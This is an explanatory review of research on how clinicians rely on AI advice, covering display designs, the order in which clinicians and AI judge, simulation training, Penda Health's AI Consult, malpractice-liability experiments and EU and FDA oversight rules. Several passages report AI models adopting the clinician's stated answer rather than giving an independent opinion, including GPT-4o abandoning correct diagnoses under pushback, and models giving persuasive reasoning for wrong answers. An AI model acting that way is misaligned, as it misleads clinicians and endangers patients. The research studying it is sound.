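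Whether clinicians should trust checked answers more depends on how many errors the checker catches. In tests on 40 real tumor board cases, Vladika and colleagues' program caught 46% of the wrong claims and wrongly flagged about 1% of the right ones. If one claim in ten were wrong before checking, about one in 18 of the claims that pass would still be wrong. Assuming errors are independent, an answer with seven claims, the median in their tests, would have about a 48% chance of being free of errors before checking and about a 66% chance if all seven claims passed. Passing the check therefore justifies more trust, but about one in three of the seven-claim answers that pass would still contain an error.

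The program also corrects the errors it finds, which improved half of the tumor board answers and made 7.5% worse. The links need checking too, because the best method for tracing a claim chose the right guideline passage first in 75% of cases on a set of questions about prostate and breast cancer.

### Visible tool use

An "agentic" AI decides when to search the literature, use a clinical calculator or analyse an image, and some systems display these steps. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine was dangerous for her because of her asthma, and changed its recommendation to verapamil.

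The example also shows a weakness of checking an answer one fact at a time. The claim "Adenosine is the first-line treatment for this heart rhythm" is true, and a guideline supports it. A clinician who checks only that claim would not discover that the answer left out the asthma.

Three physicians compared the answers that o3 with tools, o3 without tools and GPT-4o, an older model, gave to 315 cases. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84% of cases and ranked its final answer first in 49%. Yan and colleagues interpret preferring the reasoning as trust in it, and ranking the answer first as reliance on it.

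The ranking is a poor measure of trust because the physicians had to put one answer first even if they would have used none of them. The version with tools was right in 34.9% of cases. Physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers (23.9%) first, which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. But if all three answers to a case were wrong, the method would record over-reliance on one of them even if the physician trusted none of them.

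Forced ranking also exaggerates distrust, because when two answers are right, one of them still has to come second or third. This may be why physicians appeared to distrust 53% of the right answers from o3 without tools. Letting physicians reject all three answers or accept more than one would have measured trust more directly.

The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 265 cases, but the final answer was right in only 110, so at least 155 of the preferred chains of reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Preferring one chain to another doesn't mean believing it, but the physicians clearly could not pick out the right answers from the visible steps. They most often preferred the version with tools because it cited literature or guidelines. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer is still a problem even if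 it becomes rare.

Cancer specialists had similar trouble with a more realistic task. In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration* (Li, Hall and colleagues, 2026), 16 oncologists used two AI systems to prepare for a tumor board, a meeting where specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment. One was Copilot, a general assistant, and the other was a system of several AI agents built for the task. Neither source links nor records of the agents' steps brought the oncologists' trust into line with what the systems could do. They trusted the summaries of patients' records too much and were sceptical of the recommendations.

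This may have happened because specialists are more inclined to disagree with a recommendation than with a summary, which looks like clerical work. A source link also shows where a statement in the summary came from, but not what the summary left out. To find an omission, the oncologist would have to read the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing a display

A hospital can test a display by randomly assigning clinicians to see the same advice with or without it, then comparing how often each group follows right advice and wrong advice. This takes more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in how often clinicians accept wrong advice, the hospital would need about 350 responses to wrong advice in each group. If each clinician judges 20 cases and the AI is wrong in two, that means about 180 clinicians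 per group. The hospital can use fewer clinicians if it includes more AI errors than usual, which is suitable for comparing two displays but not for measuring everyday reliance.

No study has compared all these displays, so the pairings below are judgements based on how each display works and on the results so far.

| Display | Advice it suits | What to test before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Any tool, as an introduction for new users | Does the figure come from local patients, and can staff explain what it means? |
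| Confidence for the case | Risk scores and image diagnoses with many known outcomes | Is advice with 90% confidence right about 90% of the time here, and how many errors have high confidence? |
| Rating by other models | Diagnoses and plans written by an LLM | How often is the light green for errors that the LLM made unprompted, and red for sound advice? |
| Past performance on similar cases | Tools that change rarely and have a long local record | Does a poor record on similar cases predict errors in new patients? |
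| Heatmap or list of risk factors | Images with possible artefacts; scores that depend on error-prone entries | Do clinicians notice when the AI has used a pen mark or a mistyped value? |
| Similar images | Diagnoses that a specialist can make by eye | Do examples of the rival diagnosis help clinicians reject wrong advice? |
| Written reasons | Advice to clinicians who can check each step themselves | Do junior and senior staff accept more wrong advice with the reasons than without them? |
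| Claims linked to sources | Doses, drug choices and other advice based on guidelines | Do links lead to the right passage, and do clinicians catch wrong advice that cites a genuine source? |
| Visible tool use | Plans that involve searches or calculations | Do clinicians find a wrong step, or a missing fact about the patient, when they are free to reject every answer? |

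## Arranging who judges first and preparing staff

The same advice can affect clinicians differently depending on whether they see it before or after forming an opinion. A hospital can set this order when it installs a tool, and it can prepare staff for times when the tool is wrong. It can divide the work between clinicians and the tool in five main ways.

| Order of work | Independence it preserves | Time it costs | Error it invites |
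|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's, because it has not seen the clinician's opinion | Little, since the clinician starts from a finished answer | The clinician adopts a wrong answer or stops looking too soon |
| Clinician first | The clinician's | A full assessment, then a review of the advice | The clinician clings to a wrong first answer |
| Both separately, then compared | Both | A full assessment, plus time to settle disagreements | Both make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like proof |
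| AI criticises the clinician's draft plan | The clinician's, up to the draft | Little if the AI has no objection, more with each objection | The clinician takes a lack of objections as approval |
| AI sorts the cases | The clinician's, but only for cases that reach them | Saves time | A patient whom the AI wrongly rates as safe waits or gets no human assessment |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, trace the idea of AI as a critic to programs from 1983 that commented on a physician's plan instead of proposing one. They also describe a refined form of sorting by Wilder and colleagues, who trained a model to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Through training, the model became most accurate where pathologists were weakest and learned when to leave a decision to them. This division of labour can become outdated,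 because pathologists may improve at the cases they used to miss and lose practice at the ones they no longer see.

### A trial of AI-first and AI-second diagnosis

Everett and colleagues compared two of these orders in a trial. Seventy American physicians, 39 still in training, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with detailed instructions.

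In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

The researchers told the AI to analyse the case independently and then combine its opinion with the physician's. It produced a table of candidate diagnoses showing whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of the evidence. It also pointed out agreements and disagreements and invited the physician to discuss them. The AI-second group saw this synthesis immediately after the AI's analysis, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. The system failed to produce it in 10% of AI-second cases.

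| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group's first answers, without AI | 75% |
| AI-second group's final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group's final answers | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored significantly higher with AI in either order. The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). It also took slightly less time, 631 seconds per case versus 688. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six AI-second physicians who had not followed the instructions.

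This is weak evidence for putting AI first in general. The AI was more accurate than the physicians, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores. If the AI had been less accurate than the physicians, following it more would have lowered their scores. The trial also planted no errors in the AI's advice to test how each group handled them. After physicians in the AI-second group saw the AI's answer, their score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of that improvement may have come from looking at the case again, which the trial can't rule out because no group answered twice without AI.

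In Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases and scoring, physicians with ordinary GPT-4 did little better than those without it. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the larger benefit in their trial. They may be right, since physicians who paste a whole case into a prepared system can't get a poor answer because they worded a question badly. But 32% of the physicians in Goh's trial had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in Everett's. Comparing the trials can't separate the effect of the system from that of the users' greater experience.

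### When the AI adopts the physician's answer

The AI-second group was supposed to get an independent second opinion, but the AI had been given the physician's answers and often repeated them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with only 3% of cases in which the AI had not been given any answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small and covered only two of the six patients, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss.

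The shift makes agreement between physician and AI less informative. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of yes-or-no questions and an AI about 85%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the AI instead repeats the physician's answer in half of all cases, they are right 83% of the time when they agree. A physician who doesn't know about the copying will be too confident when the AI agrees.

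*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight AI models on 61 published cases. The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given a clinician's notes that listed it than when they worked alone. When the notes left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

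Models that were less likely to adopt a clinician's wrong diagnosis were often less likely to accept a correct one too. GPT-4o always accepted a correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for it, but it also switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 made that mistake only 6–7% of the time, but accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. Lopez and colleagues therefore advise physicians to get the AI's opinion before sharing their own if the model tends to agree with them, and to use a model that rarely changes its answer as a separate second opinion instead of debating with it. They also found that adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes recovered much of the lost accuracy.

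Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital should test the one it plans to use. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes a suitable test. After a model answers a case correctly, a physician, three unanimous physicians or a hospital review committee tells it that the answer is wrong.

Software could also keep both opinions independent by running the AI without the physician's opinion and withholding its answer until the physician has answered. This doesn't save time, because the physician still has to do a full assessment.

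### Committing to a judgement before seeing advice

Software can make clinicians judge first by hiding the AI's advice until they have entered their own answer. They can then compare that answer with the AI's, and the hospital gets the record of first answers it needs to measure how much clinicians rely on the AI.

Research on AI advice usually cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) for the requirement that people answer before seeing the advice. *To Trust or to Think*, which reports the experiment, credits earlier studies with the finding that people decide better if they answer first. It calls the requirement a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think at the moment of decision. In the experiment, 199 American adults recruited online looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient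 correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, participants in the three forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They also followed the wrong suggestion less often (48% against 64%). But people with no AI did better than both groups, finding the right ingredient for these meals 49% of the time.

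Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no difference to accuracy (57% and 56%). These averages imply that participants who had to stop and think were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). The experiment supports making people pause, but the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so it gives no reason to prefer having them commit to an answer first over having them wait 30 seconds.

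Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's advice has produced mixed results. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists who read the image first still often abandoned a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI's suggestion. When their diagnosis was wrong and the AI disagreed, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the specialist. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion. Committing to an answer first can also make people too attached to it, which may be why the physicians who used CORA often rejected its correct advice.

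The main practical objection to making people commit to a judgment before they see AI advice is that it slows their work and annoys them. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, cite studies in which people using such designs accepted less AI advice, whether or not it was right, and considered the systems less useful. Ophthalmologists in another study disliked having to justify certain decisions because it added steps to their work. In an experiment under time pressure, non-experts who saw the advice first answered faster than those who saw it after deciding, and about as accurately.

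The annoyance may be tolerable. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not trust or like them significantly less. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked least, so a hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey could remove a useful safeguard. The lost time is a stronger objection, especially if staff type a meaningless first answer to get to the advice. A hospital could require only a one-line answer, and only when a wrong recommendation could do serious harm.

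### Advice during an emergency

Trauma teams often decide before an AI has enough information to recommend anything. Mastrianni and colleagues tested whether such teams need recommendations or only a clear summary of the patient's condition. They recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems and analysed the decisions of 34. In 12 simulated cases, each participant decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants heard each case described for about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish.

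In three cases they had no AI support. In three others, a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values and changes. In the other six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance (0.8 to 2.0). But results with the two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that recommendations add anything to a good summary.

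| Display | Correct, if the participant settled on an answer during the report | Correct, if they settled on it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Chance or easier cases may also explain part of the apparent benefit. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, participants had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. In the others, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and a right answer to a wrong one twice after seeing an incorrect one. Together, these changes raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but accuracy was around ten points higher with recommendations than without AI. Participants who settled on an answer during the report also did better in the cases with recommendations, although both displays looked the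 same until the report ended.

Participants usually committed to an answer without software forcing them to. They made about half of their first decisions after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs, before the physical examination findings. The recommendation then served as a check. One emergency physician said disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. An earlier recommendation would influence more decisions, but the AI would have to make it with less information.

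A wrong recommendation can also help clinicians if they treat it as a starting point. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in up to six difficult cases each. In records of 6,928 earlier patients, the AI's treatment choices had looked better than physicians' overall, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

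| Advice | Physicians' decisions that experts rated optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those shown a list of options to avoid, but no format significantly improved on unaided decisions. The single-recommendation group's decisions were much better than the recommendations. When the recommended plan was poor, they often chose a similar one, for example with a little more fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and suggest that a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. This explanation is tentative, because only seven participants wrote that the AI made them think harder.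 The physicians were still somewhat over-reliant, since they moved towards the exact recommended plan about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

### Practising with an AI that fails

Clinicians may go months without noticing an error by a good tool, so they get little practice at rejecting wrong advice. The 20-hour course on LLMs in Qazi and colleagues' trial did not stop planted errors from lowering physicians' scores. Simulation might help more, because staff have to act on the advice and then find out what they missed.

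In a commentary titled *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) recommend exposing clinicians to AI errors in simulated cases, where neither following nor overriding the AI can harm a patient. Before the exercise, instructors should explain the AI's role and its known limits. Afterwards, the team should hold a structured debriefing to examine how it responded to the wrong advice. They also want the simulated AI to be as slow, uncertain and fallible as the real one, because practice with an unusually cooperative system could mislead staff.

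A sepsis exercise could include several correct alerts, a false alarm and a patient with sepsis for whom no alert sounds. If the AI always failed, staff would learn to reject it. With a mix of cases, instructors could discuss both under-reliance and over-reliance, and ask what in the chart should have made the team suspicious.

The exercise also lets a team agree on roles before an emergency. Participants in the trauma experiment worried that rejecting an AI recommendation might make colleagues distrust them, and a surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in real time. The leader could state a plan before anyone reads out the recommendation, and a named person could then check the recommendation against the patient's condition. This would keep the leader's judgement independent and give junior staff permission to object.

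Shaikh and Eppich present no trial data. They acknowledge that the standard scales for rating teamwork in simulations don't measure how well a team overrides an AI, and that nobody has yet followed trainees to see whether such practice improves their work with patients. A hospital that tries this training should therefore measure how staff respond to right and wrong AI advice before the exercise and again some months later.

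### How AI Consult changed at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tried two ways of timing advice from an LLM tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button in the patient's record to ask for advice.

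Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined the use of Penda's AI tool in 258,106 visits to 16 clinics and spoke to 42 staff (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some clinicians at first feared that the tool would replace them, but said that training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool changed their minds. Penda also added a shorter form of advice after complaints that the answers were too long, and this became the most popular form. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

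Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. That saves time if they are right, but clinicians who are confidently wrong will not ask for help. Obong’o and colleagues therefore recommended alternatives to giving advice only on request.

Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background and critiques the clinician's notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can open, and a red alert is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

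Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much the timing of the check mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also added the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case an alert was coming.

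Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. The software also checked the other clinicians' notes but did not show them the results. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group would have, in 35–40% of visits.

Managers then began an active campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and explained the tool's strengths and limits. Teaching sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician also saw their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

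Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

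Korom and colleagues conclude that the active support made the tool more effective. The fall in unresolved alerts fits this, but the intervals in the table overlap, and the clinicians had also become more used to the tool. During the first month, Penda's engineers had fixed a delay that often made the advice arrive too late. No clinics got the faster software without the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects. AI Consult used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI funded the study and employed some of its authors.

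Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they did not feel better, a difference that was not significant. A randomized trial in Nairobi is a stronger test of whether the tool improves care.

Over the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert on the first check also fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that the AI accepted.

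Penda's campaign rewarded clinicians for resolving alerts rather than for good judgement. The reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert about treatment. In the other 32%, a clinician who changed the plan to clear the alert could have replaced acceptable treatment with something worse and still received a better score. Penda could reduce the pressure to clear alerts by having a senior clinician review a sample of rejected alerts and crediting clinicians who were right to reject them.

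## Settling responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and patients

At Penda, a clinician who left an alert unresolved got a worse score even if the alert was wrong. Fear of blame or a lawsuit can put similar pressure on clinicians elsewhere. After a patient is harmed, others may blame the clinician for following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. If they punish one mistake more than the other, the safest choice for the clinician can differ from the best one for the patient.

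### Two ways to be blamed

On average, following advice is better for the patient when the probability *p* that it is right exceeds *H* / (*B* + *H*). As before, *H* is the harm from following wrong advice and *B* is the benefit of following right advice. A clinician who wanted only to avoid blame would use a different threshold. If *F* is the blame for following wrong advice and *R* is the blame for rejecting right advice, the expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *F* for following and *p* × *R* for rejecting. Following is therefore safer for the clinician when

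*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*).

The two thresholds match only if *F* / *R* equals *H* / *B*, so that the blame for each error is proportional to the patient's loss from it. If wrong advice does four times as much harm as right advice does good, the patient benefits on average only from following advice that is right more than 80% of the time. But if rejecting right advice attracts three times as much blame as following wrong advice, the clinician can expect less blame for following any advice that is right more than 25% of the time.

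A clinician can be blamed for rejecting correct AI advice. For example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. AI flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, so the patient gets t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. There was a bleed, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The next time the AI flags a scan that looks clean, the radiologist can avoid the risk of blame by asking for another scan, even though the delay could harm a patient who needs the drug quickly. Asking for another scan may be the right policy if one such flag in 20 is correct, but the radiologist would have the same legal reason to ask if only one in 1,000 were.

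Suppose a hospital's AI recommends the standard chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, but her oncologist suspects that it is too high for her. If the oncologist follows the advice and the dose harms her, a lawyer can argue that a careful doctor would have noticed the danger, but the oncologist can reply that both the AI and normal practice supported the decision. If the oncologist lowers the dose and the cancer spreads, the oncologist doesn't have that defense. An oncologist worried about a lawsuit might therefore give the standard dose despite the doubt.

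Physicians worry about being blamed for following AI. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned that relying on it uncritically could amount to negligence. But experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting AI advice can be legally riskier than following it.

### How jurors judge physicians who disagree with AI

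Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two malpractice cases, one about a missed brain bleed and one about a missed lung abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist was liable. These were the results for the brain bleed:

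| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "no bleed" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The last figure comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), which also reports that 78.7% sided with the patient's family when AI had found the lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, support for the radiologist fell by about 17 percentage points when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed, and rose by only about six when the AI had also missed it. The six-point rise could be due to chance.

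The jurors had some reason to be harsher, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed. But they couldn't judge how reliable the warning was without knowing how often the AI raises false alarms. If it flags 20 healthy scans for every bleed, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of its flags. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the error rate, so a hospital that has measured its AI's error rate locally may also have useful evidence for court.

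The order of work can also affect whom people hold responsible. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up from March 2026 in which 282 people judged the brain bleed case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it; in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. When the radiologist read the scan once, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, acknowledges that the benefit may come from judging the scan before seeing the AI's result rather than from reading it twice. No group was asked to judge a radiologist who read the scan twice after the flag.

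In all these cases the radiologist missed the abnormality, either by disagreeing with the AI or by making the same mistake. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared following AI advice with rejecting it. The study used the ovarian cancer scenario, in which the AI recommends the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, the study included German physicians as well as laypeople from both countries.

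| Treatment given | 1,202 US laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave, and the standard dose raised it by 0.29 whether or not the AI had recommended it. A physician who rejected standard advice lost both. German laypeople gave more weight to the standard dose, while the physicians gave more weight to the AI. The American result repeats the pattern that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found in March 2020 with the same scenario, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

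Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were equivalent. Their test used a generous threshold, treating differences of less than half a standard deviation as equivalent. It would also count the penalty German laypeople imposed for rejecting standard advice as no difference, although that penalty was statistically significant. A physician considering nonstandard AI advice can conclude only that neither choice carries a large penalty.

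Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think that a careful physician could have made any of these decisions. They also judged without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with others. Most real malpractice cases settle out of court, and there are few precedents involving AI. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which mistakes attract more blame than to how often a physician would lose a malpractice case.

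They also cover only patients who came to harm. A physician's total legal risk depends on how often each way of working causes harm, so following a very inaccurate AI could lead to more lawsuits even if jurors were lenient in each one.

### Who else could carry the blame

In the United States, negligence law generally holds the physician responsible even when AI contributed to the decision, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals may share the risk, depending on the facts, and vendors have limited exposure. Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim noted that the public also consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

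*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in two non-medical scenarios. About a third assigned some of it to the AI system. When they learned that the AI was not a legal person and had to divide the fault again, they often moved its share to the user or the victim. Jurors who did the same in a malpractice case could blame the clinician or the patient for a fault in the software or in the hospital's decision to install it.

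In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such a clause can make a hospital pay for claims against the vendor.

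The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from these changes. Still, it makes sense to hold a hospital responsible for requiring a product, because the hospital can test it on thousands of records, which a physician cannot do. The proposal to protect physicians who use AI "as intended" is harder to judge. If vendors' instructions always tell physicians to verify the output, a physician who follows wrong advice may not have used the product as intended.

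### Legal duties of oversight in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

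These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency triage of patients.

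A device model that is lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly. The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and users of AI previously had to "ensure" that their staff understood it well enough. Now the Commission and member states must support providers and users in developing that understanding.

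Technical standards for high-risk AI were already late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

American rules approach oversight through the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions that decision support must meet to avoid regulation as a device:

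- It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

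AI that reads X-rays fails the first condition, however well it explains its output. The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

The FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can qualify for this leniency, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. An alert that predicts sepsis a few hours ahead is closer to the second kind. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now thinks software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, but has not defined "time-critical". The agency will also consider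 how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible. A product could meet it even if no clinician reviewed the reasons for a recommendation, so a hospital can't treat "not a device" status as evidence that oversight takes place.

### Can one busy clinician provide oversight?

A clinician has to notice that advice is wrong before overriding it. Physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues often failed to notice, despite immediate feedback. In the trauma simulation, the advice often appeared after participants had moved on.

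Experienced clinicians can catch some visible errors, such as false aneurysm marks. But when the model misses a patient, there is no alert to override, and a clinician who sees only a few alerts per shift is unlikely to notice a fall in the model's accuracy. Individual clinicians can therefore check recommendations if they have enough time, but the hospital has to look for missed patients and changes in accuracy.

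Telling clinicians that they are responsible may not help much. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 licensed physicians diagnose ten written cases, see GPT-5.2's diagnosis, and revise their own if the two disagreed. Different groups of physicians received different statements about responsibility.

| Responsibility, as described to physicians | Final diagnoses that were correct |
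|---|---|
| No special statement | 59.2% |
| Entirely the physician's | 59.6% |
| Shared equally | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic", with a reminder when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

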